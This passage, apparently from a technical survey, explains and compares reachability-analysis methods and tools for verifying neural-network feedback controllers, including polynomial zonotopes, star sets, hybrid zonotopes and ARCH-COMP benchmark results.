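Sherlock needs a ReLU in the output layer, so Schilling and colleagues changed the controllers in the last four rows. The altered systems no longer meet the original specifications, and those rows compare only run times and computed sets. JuliaReach solved all of these problems with the original controllers.

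On the unicycle and TORA, JuliaReach had to split the initial set and Sherlock did not. Without splitting, JuliaReach's final set for the unicycle reached slightly beyond the target in one coordinate. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to the zonotope approximation of the network, which is coarse for these two controllers. But Sherlock also passes on a polynomial relation between state and action, so JuliaReach's loss of this link is another possible cause.

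Tests by Trapiello and colleagues suggest that the cause is the lost link between state and action. Their method encloses each neuron in the same kind of parallelogram but keeps the variables shared, and it verified both problems without splitting. Verifying TORA took 0.18 seconds with a time step of 0.01, and 1.5 seconds with a time step of 0.001, which meant 20,000 steps. The evidence is indirect because they replaced each differential equation with a discrete-time approximation, which is easier to analyse.

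Trapiello and colleagues kept shared variables, but for a double pendulum with initial intervals 0.3 wide, the errors of their affine models built up until the analysis failed. They then split the initial set, using the shared variables to choose where to cut. The variables of the initial set remain in the final set, so the length of their generators there shows which initial direction matters most. With 20 pieces, the proof took 5.1 seconds.

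### Polynomial zonotopes

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, avoid the conversion altogether by using one kind of set for both plant and network. A polynomial zonotope has the form

$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) G_i + \sum_j \beta_j\, H_j, \qquad \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1].$$

The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers, and $G_i$ and $H_j$ are generators. Each variable $\alpha_k$ can appear in many terms, but each $\beta_j$ multiplies only one generator. The set resembles a Taylor model whose remainder is a zonotope instead of a box.

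For each neuron, the method chooses a quadratic approximation, substitutes the incoming set into it and adds the error as a new generator with its own $\beta$. One of the formulas for ReLUs gives $(x+1)^2/4$ on $[-1, 1]$, which is the order-2 Bernstein polynomial from the running example.

When the method combines state and action, it keeps the link by stacking the coefficients that belong to the same $\alpha_k$, and it does the same for each $\beta_j$ that was already in the state before the network ran. An error in the state and its effect on the action can therefore partly cancel, which is impossible with a remainder box. Kochdumper and colleagues say that this zonotope remainder prevents the rapid growth seen in Taylor models. However, the method preserves only the linear effect of each error. For example, squaring a set that contains $\alpha_1 + \beta_1$ produces the term $2\alpha_1\beta_1$,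 and the method gives this term a new variable.

The method was much faster than JuliaReach on three of the problems in the last table. It took 3 seconds instead of 93 on the unicycle, 7 instead of 29 on the airplane, and 13 instead of 2,040 on TORA. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's slower times to the dependencies it loses when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. They took those times from the earlier publication, but a different processor cannot explain the factor of 150 on TORA. The quadratic neuron models and the different plant analysis may explain part of it. The method failed on one small benchmark with a tanh controller, which POLAR solved in 3 seconds.

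Kochdumper and colleagues built their method into CORA. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) documents that year's competition, in which both CORA and JuliaReach took part.

### Star sets

A star set has generators and variables like a zonotope, but linear inequalities restrict the variables. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses these inequalities to compute exact reachable sets for linear discrete-time plants with ReLU controllers. At each neuron whose input can change sign, the method cuts the star in two and adds to each part the inequality for its side.

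In the running example, $x_{t+1} = x_t - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t)$, the initial star is $x = \alpha$ with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. For $\alpha \ge 0$, the action is $-\alpha$ and the next state is 0. For $\alpha < 0$, the action is 0 and the next state is $\alpha$. The union of the next states is exactly $[-1, 0]$. Each piece keeps the inequality that produced it, so the analysis applies an action only to the states that lead to it. The earlier polytope method of Xiang and colleagues did not record these inequalities.

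In the worst case, every cut doubles the number of stars, so the approximate version encloses them all in a single box at the end of each control step. It keeps the link between state and action within the step but loses it when the next step starts from a box with new variables. In a test on an emergency braking system, Tran and colleagues found the whole range of initial conditions for which they could guarantee safety, whereas the polytope method could not prove safety at all.

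Tran and colleagues' tool NNV implements these algorithms but keeps the shared variables only for linear plants. The unicycle is nonlinear, and Schilling and colleagues report that NNV's sets for it widened quickly and that the tool ran out of memory before finishing.

### Exact graphs with hybrid zonotopes

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose variables must satisfy a set of linear equations. A hybrid zonotope also has variables that can only be −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the general form as

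$$G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b + c, \qquad A^c \xi^c + A^b \xi^b = d,$$

where the entries of $\xi^c$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and those of $\xi^b$ are −1 or 1. The two-valued variables let the set bend, so it can match the graph of a ReLU exactly. On $[-1, 1]$, one way to write the graph is

$$x = \tfrac12(\xi_1 - \xi_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12(1 + \xi_1),$$
$$\xi_1 + \xi_3 = b - 1, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 = -b - 1, \qquad b \in \{-1, 1\}.$$

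If $b = 1$, the last equation forces $\xi_2 = -1$, and the ReLU's output equals $x$. If $b = -1$, the equation before it forces $\xi_1 = -1$, and the output is zero. In the running example, $\xi_1$ cancels because state and action share it, so the next state is $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -\tfrac12(1 + \xi_2)$, which ranges over exactly $[-1, 0]$.

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) derives the exact next set for a linear plant with a ReLU controller in this way. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) credits the "memory feature" of zonotopes with making the exact network description usable in closed loops. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) keeps the description compact by constructing the network's graph so that its size grows only linearly.

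The set is hard to use once it is built. To decide whether it touches an unsafe region, a solver may have to search up to $2^m$ combinations of the $m$ two-valued variables. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes this as transferring the complexity to a mixed-integer solver. The 2022 method needs such a solver even to find the input range of each neuron. The representation is also exact only for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, not for sigmoid or tanh.

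The 2026 work on recurrent controllers replaces some of the ReLU graphs with triangles, which can lose part of the link between state and action again. For example, the controller $-[\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)]$ brings every state to 0 in one step. If the analysis uses a triangle only for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the computed next set is $[0, 0.5]$ instead of the single point 0. With triangles for both neurons, it is $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

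### The remaining leaks

Taylor models lose the link in the remainder interval, which can take one value in the state and another in the action. In the running example with an order-1 Taylor model, the next state is $(x_0 - 1)/2$ plus a remainder in $[0, 0.5]$. In the second step, this remainder enters once through the state and again, multiplied by $-1/3$, through the action, and the computed set is $[-1.17, 0.5]$. A symbolic zonotope with the same slopes and error sizes adds the two effects before taking a range and gets $[-1, 0.33]$. POLAR's symbolic remainders apply this idea between the layers of the network.

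The approximate star method and the Reach-LP of Everett and colleagues start each step from a simpler shape, which keeps the link between state and action within the step but brings back the wrapping effect. For the moving mass, starting each step from a box gave a position bound of ±1.25 after ten steps, instead of about ±0.0015.

Every step and every neuron can add generators, so tools must occasionally merge the small ones. Suppose the state is $s_1 + 0.01(s_2 + \dots + s_{11})$ and the controller applies $u = -x$, so that the next state is exactly 0. If the tool merges the action's ten small generators into $0.1s_{12}$, they no longer cancel those in the state, and the next state becomes $\pm 0.2$. JuliaReach reduces the network's output in this way, and Kochdumper and colleagues recommend reducing after every layer of a deep network. Trapiello and colleagues instead reduce the state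 at the end of each step, keeping up to 200 variables. The controller analysis then starts from the reduced set, so the next action is still linked to the current state, but the merged part is no longer linked to the initial state.

When a controller has several actions, a method can also lose the relation between them. For example, suppose a vehicle turns at a rate equal to the difference between its two wheel speeds, and its controller sends $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to both wheels, so it always drives straight. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, separate output ranges allow turning rates up to $\pm 1$, and separate affine bounds for each wheel still allow up to $\pm 0.5$ with the best slope. A symbolic zonotope gives 0, because both actions contain the same error variable, which cancels in the subtraction.

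A polynomial that preserves the link can still give a loose range if a tool bounds its terms one by one. In the running example, this widens the order-2 result from $[-1, 0.25]$ to $[-1, 0.5]$. Kochdumper and colleagues use term-by-term bounds because they need a range for every neuron, and exact ranges would take too long to compute.

Bounding each term separately can cancel out the benefit of a better approximation. Trapiello and colleagues approximate the ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ with the quadratic $0.5x^2 + 0.5x$, which has an error of only $[0, 0.125]$. Bounded term by term, the quadratic gives a next set of $[-1.125, 0.5]$, which is wider than the $[-1, 0.5]$ from their simple parallelogram. They suggest splitting the variables' ranges into smaller pieces when time allows. For the order-2 model above, one split at $x = 0$ lowers the upper bound from 0.5 to 0.31.

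## Which methods give the tightest sets, and at what cost?

The best evidence comes from the 2023 study of POLAR-Express and the annual ARCH competition, whose latest report appeared in July 2026. Both run several tools on the same problems, and in both, tools that keep some relation between state and action solved the most problems. Polynomial relations seem to work better when the initial set is wide, and linear ones when there are many state variables. Splitting and the choice of settings also strongly affect the results.

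### The POLAR-Express study

POLAR-Express differs from POLAR mainly in using the exact error formula for ReLU neurons instead of sampling, and in spreading the work within each layer over several processor threads. On a controller with 300 ReLU neurons, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds instead of 7.1 and gave tighter sets. Multithreading cut the time for the quadrotor from 1,007 to 529 seconds but slowed down small problems.

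Wang and colleagues ran seven tools on one six-core computer, with a small graphics card for alpha-beta-CROWN. The totals below cover their 29 cases and count proofs and disproofs together. Times are in seconds, and "unknown" means the tool reached no verdict.

| Tool | Cases it could handle | Decided | TORA, sigmoid (4 state variables) | Attitude control (6) | Quadrotor (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
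| POLAR-Express | 29 | 29 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 529 |
| CORA | 28 | 25 | 2.7 | 1.9 | unknown |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 | 19.5 | 19.9 | unknown |
| Verisig 2.0 | 17 | 13 | 24.3 | unknown | unknown |
| RINO | 17 | 12 | 0.6 | 121 | crashed |
| alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow* | 29 | 2 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | 29 | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

RINO describes the plant's motion with a polynomial in time whose coefficients are intervals. Like Verisig 2.0, it works only with smooth activation functions.

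POLAR-Express was faster than CORA in 19 of the 25 cases that both tools decided. CORA was faster in the other six, including attitude control and a spacecraft docking problem.

The evidence on tightness is weaker because the study plots the sets without giving their sizes, and the plots leave out JuliaReach and RINO. On the small problems, the sets from POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 almost coincide, but on the larger ones, Verisig's sets are much wider or stop early.

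Wang and colleagues were testing their own tool, and they chose the settings for the other six. They tried to make the tools produce sets of similar size before comparing times. They found that CORA's sets for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated trajectories. CORA's developers confirmed a bug, and the table shows the results after a fix.

Some of the times are still a poor measure of the methods. JuliaReach's times normally exclude a warm-up run, but Wang and colleagues timed the first run, which took 16 to 21 seconds on every problem with two to four state variables, whatever the plant or network. They found that memory allocation took up the largest share of that time. Julia also compiles code when it first runs, so much of the time is probably fixed start-up overhead.

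Such comparisons can go out of date quickly. In 2023, CORA covered only 20 of the quadrotor problem's 50 control steps in 2,297 seconds. In the 2026 competition, its developers verified nearly the same problem in 33 seconds, using a newer version and their own settings.

### Can symbolic bounds rescue the simple combination?

Wang and colleagues suggest that simply combining a network verifier with a plant reachability tool could be worth trying again, because newer verifiers use symbolic bounds that give tighter output ranges and track how the output depends on the input.

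Their experiment tests only the first of these benefits, since Flow* received only an interval of actions. As an earlier section reported, this combination proved none of the properties. It also reached no verdict after three hours on an extra problem, in which a quadrotor follows a planner that changes direction. POLAR-Express verified that problem in 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 961 seconds.

CROWN-Reach, developed at the University of Illinois, uses the second benefit. It also pairs CROWN-style bounds with Flow*, but according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, it combines the linear bounds symbolically with the plant's Taylor models. It can split the initial set and process the cells in parallel.

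Three of the 2026 competition problems are the same as, or close to, problems in the 2023 study.

| Problem | Range only (2023) | CROWN-Reach (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, sigmoid | no verdict after 218 s | verified in 7.1 s |
| TORA, ReLU and tanh | no verdict after 109 s | verified in 5.9 s |
| Attitude control | no verdict after 583 s | verified in 3.2 s |

If a computed set is too large to prove the property, running the same computation on a faster computer won't help. Newer software and better settings may have contributed to the improvement, but it most likely came from passing the linear bounds to the plant tool. Combining a verifier with a plant tool is competitive when the verifier uses symbolic bound propagation and the plant tool receives the bounds as functions of the state.

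It is not entirely clear how much of the relation between state and action CROWN-Reach keeps, because its developers had not yet published the algorithm when the competition report appeared. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* lists it among tools that typically connect the analysis of the network to that of the system through intervals, for example by converting the Taylor model of the state to a box before running CROWN. CROWN-Reach may do this and still keep some of the relation, because it can substitute the original Taylor model into the linear functions that CROWN returns. Those functions would still have looser bounds, because the box discards relations among the state variables.

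### The 2026 ARCH competition

In the ARCH competition, each team configures its own tool, and all the tools run on the same server. Four tools took part in the neural-controller category in 2026. The 12 benchmarks had 23 variants in total, of which CROWN-Reach decided 21, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. CORA solved one more variant with a smaller initial set.

These totals include problems that are poor tests of tightness. Two variants have controllers that violate the specification, which a single trajectory can show. Another eight are versions of the aircraft system VerticalCAS in which the tools fix the pilot's acceleration in advance instead of covering every acceleration the specification allows. The remaining 13 need a computed set tight enough for a proof. Times are in seconds, with the number of cells in brackets where the report gives it.

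| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| TORA, ReLU and tanh | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Double pendulum | 4 | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 (split) | 135 (640) | unknown |
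| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | smaller set only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |

CROWN-Reach proved 11 of the 13, CORA 10 and JuliaReach 9. No tool was fastest on all of them. JuliaReach loses the link from state to action, but it was by far the fastest on the two easy TORA problems. On the harder TORA problem, it needed 240 cells, while CROWN-Reach needed 12.

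The quadrotor gives the clearest evidence for polynomial sets, because its initial set is 0.8 wide in six coordinates. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach. JuliaReach could prove the property only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each of those six coordinates. But on the double pendulum, CORA found no proof, while the other two tools succeeded by splitting.

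Wide initial sets probably also explain the docking result. In the 2023 study, CORA verified a docking problem whose initial positions spanned 2 units and whose initial velocities were fixed. In the 2026 problem, the initial positions span 36 units and the initial velocities are uncertain, and CORA's computed set grew out of control. The controller and horizon also differed, so the comparison is not exact. JuliaReach proved the 2026 property after halving the range of initial velocities.

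The cart and pole problem requires 500 network evaluations, one every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. The competition report suggests that such frequent control steps add to the over-approximation. CORA succeeded only with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each coordinate.

The fourth tool, immrax, attempted six of the 23 variants, but it treated the controller as acting continuously instead of holding each action for a control step. Its times, such as 0.04 seconds for TORA with a sigmoid controller, are therefore not comparable with those in the table above. The difference can also change whether a system meets its specification. The single pendulum violates its specification under continuous feedback, whereas the other three tools verified the version with held actions. For attitude control, the report's table marks immrax's result as a violation, but the text describes a proof.

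Running every tool on one server makes the comparison much fairer, but not completely fair. CROWN-Reach processed its cells for the quadrotor and navigation problems in parallel, whereas JuliaReach processed its 240 TORA cells one after another. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for each benchmark. The report gives plots but no set sizes, so a proof shows only that the set was tight enough to verify that specification.

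The problems were not new to the teams either. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks, and the verdicts of the four returning tools hardly changed in 2026. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the hard TORA problem falling from 232 to 66 seconds. All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so the competition provides little evidence about large networks.

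### The cost of a polynomial

A polynomial of order $k$ in $n$ variables can have

$$\binom{n+k}{k} = \frac{(n+k)!}{n!\,k!}$$

terms, counting the constant. A linear function has only $n + 1$.

| State variables | Linear | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 13 | 455 | 1,820 |
| 72 | 73 | 67,525 | 1,282,975 |

Doubling the number of variables from 6 to 12 gives a full order-3 polynomial more than five times as many terms. The work of multiplying two polynomials grows faster, because every term of one is paired with every term of the other. Two full order-3 polynomials give about 7,000 pairs in 6 variables and 207,000 in 12. The analysis repeats these calculations for every neuron. Many coefficients may be zero in practice, but including time as a variable adds more terms.

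In return, the higher-order terms keep the error small on wider sets. For example, when the pendulum's angle $x$ is in $[-r, r]$, we can approximate the $\sin x$ in its equation by $x$ or, with a higher-order term, by $x - x^3/6$.

| $r$ | Largest error of $x$ | Largest error of the cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00017 | 0.00000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.00026 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.24 |

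At $r = 0.1$ the linear error is negligible for most purposes. At $r = 2$ it exceeds the sine's maximum value, while the cubic still roughly follows the curve. Splitting the set is the alternative to using a higher order, but it takes a lot of computation when many coordinates are wide, which is why CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 cells for the quadrotor.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* applies linear relations to a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. Its tool keeps only linear terms, plus optional products of a state variable with time, so storage grows with $n^2$. On a fast graphics card, it took 0.20 seconds for the swarm and 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position coordinates, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large as sets estimated from 100,000 samples.

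The results were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. The computed ranges for the position of the arm's tip were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled ones. Splitting the initial set into 512 cells reduced these factors to 1.5 and 1.4 but took about seven times as much computation.

Computing tight sets was even harder over long horizons. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median ratio of computed to sampled volume rose from 1.9 to 18.6 when the horizon became five times longer. These medians exclude runs in which the computed volume became infinite. Splitting into eight cells reduced the ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite volume from 42% to 24%.

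In the same work, immrax was slightly faster than the new tool on a quadrotor model but gave much looser sets. Up to 95% of immrax's runs produced sets of infinite volume, which suggests that linear relations can be worth the extra computation compared with boxes. The new tool's developers chose the settings for immrax in this test.

### Treating the loop as one function

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) introduces DeepNNC, which analyzes the controller and plant together. It treats the state at a chosen time as a single function $\phi$ of the initial state. The tool simulates the closed loop from selected initial states and searches for the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. Every simulation uses the controller's true action, so the analysis includes no impossible pairs of state and action.

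To cover the states between the simulated points, the method needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $\phi$. On an interval $[a, b]$ of initial states, $\phi$ cannot fall below

$$\frac{\phi(a) + \phi(b)}{2} - \frac{L(b - a)}{2}.$$

The upper bound has a plus sign instead. The search splits the interval with the worst bound at the point where the worst value could occur, simulates from that point, and repeats until the gap is small.

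In the running example, $\phi(x) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, the correct Lipschitz constant is 1. Simulating from the two endpoints gives the bounds $[-1.5, 0.5]$. Another simulation from $-0.5$ raises the lower bound to $-1$, and one from $0.5$ reduces the upper bound to $0.25$. Further simulations bring the bounds as close to the true set $[-1, 0]$ as desired.

Zhang and colleagues' proof that the bounds are sound requires a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the true one, but the tool only estimates the constant, by multiplying the steepest slope between simulated points by a safety factor. This estimate can be too small. For $|x|$ on $[-1, 1]$, both endpoints give 1, so the estimated slope is 0 and the first lower bound is 1 instead of 0. Starting with more points makes such an error less likely but cannot rule it out. Unless a separate argument bounds the constant, the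 result is a good estimate of the reachable set but is not proven to contain it.

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepNNC on six plants, each with two to four state variables and four controllers. It took less than four seconds in every case, and they report average speedups of 56 times over Verisig 2.0 and 768 times over ReachNN*. Several of the times for the other tools, including 13,350 seconds for ReachNN* on TORA, match times Huang and colleagues published in 2022, so the tools may not all have run on the same computer.

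They also measured areas, which most comparisons leave out. In the six cases they list, DeepNNC's sets were between 4% and 77% smaller than those of Verisig 2.0. Their figures show that DeepNNC's sets had about twice the area or more of the region found by a grid search in five of the cases, and 26 times the area in the sixth, although they describe the sets as only slightly larger than that region.

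The search nests one coordinate inside another, so the number of simulations grows with dimension as fast as the number of cells does in splitting. Zhang and colleagues applied the tool to an airplane with 12 state variables, six of them uncertain, but they used only a small part of the initial set, to show that the system is unsafe.

### Training the controller for verification

If the designer can still change the controller, training can make it easier to verify. Huang and colleagues did this in 2019 by penalising a large Lipschitz constant. More recent methods train on sets of states.

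The navigation benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* tests the idea with two controllers for the same task, in which a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Both controllers are neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from individual states, and the other with a method that updates them from whole sets of states.

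The second network was easier for all three tools that use held actions. CORA's time fell from 412 to 2.3 seconds, and it no longer had to split the initial set. CROWN-Reach needed 25 cells instead of 640, and JuliaReach found a proof, which it had not done for the first network. For CORA, changing the controller made more difference than switching to either of the other tools. The benchmark has only one network of each kind, which is too few to tell how often set-based training helps this much.

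*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* makes the size of the computed set part of the training objective. For each training example, it adds up the widths of the computed set over all coordinates and time steps to get a number $V$, and then minimises

$$\text{tracking or prediction error} + \lambda \log(1 + V),$$

averaged over the examples. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between performance and small sets. The tool can calculate how $V$ changes with each network weight, so ordinary gradient-based training works. Early in training, the sets can become so large that the gradients are useless. To avoid this, training starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually.

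In tests on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, this training made the computed sets much tighter and performance slightly worse. The volumes of the sets came much closer to those estimated by simulation. Some tests used a learned model of the plant, and for these the guarantee covers only the model unless the analysis adds a bound on the model's error.
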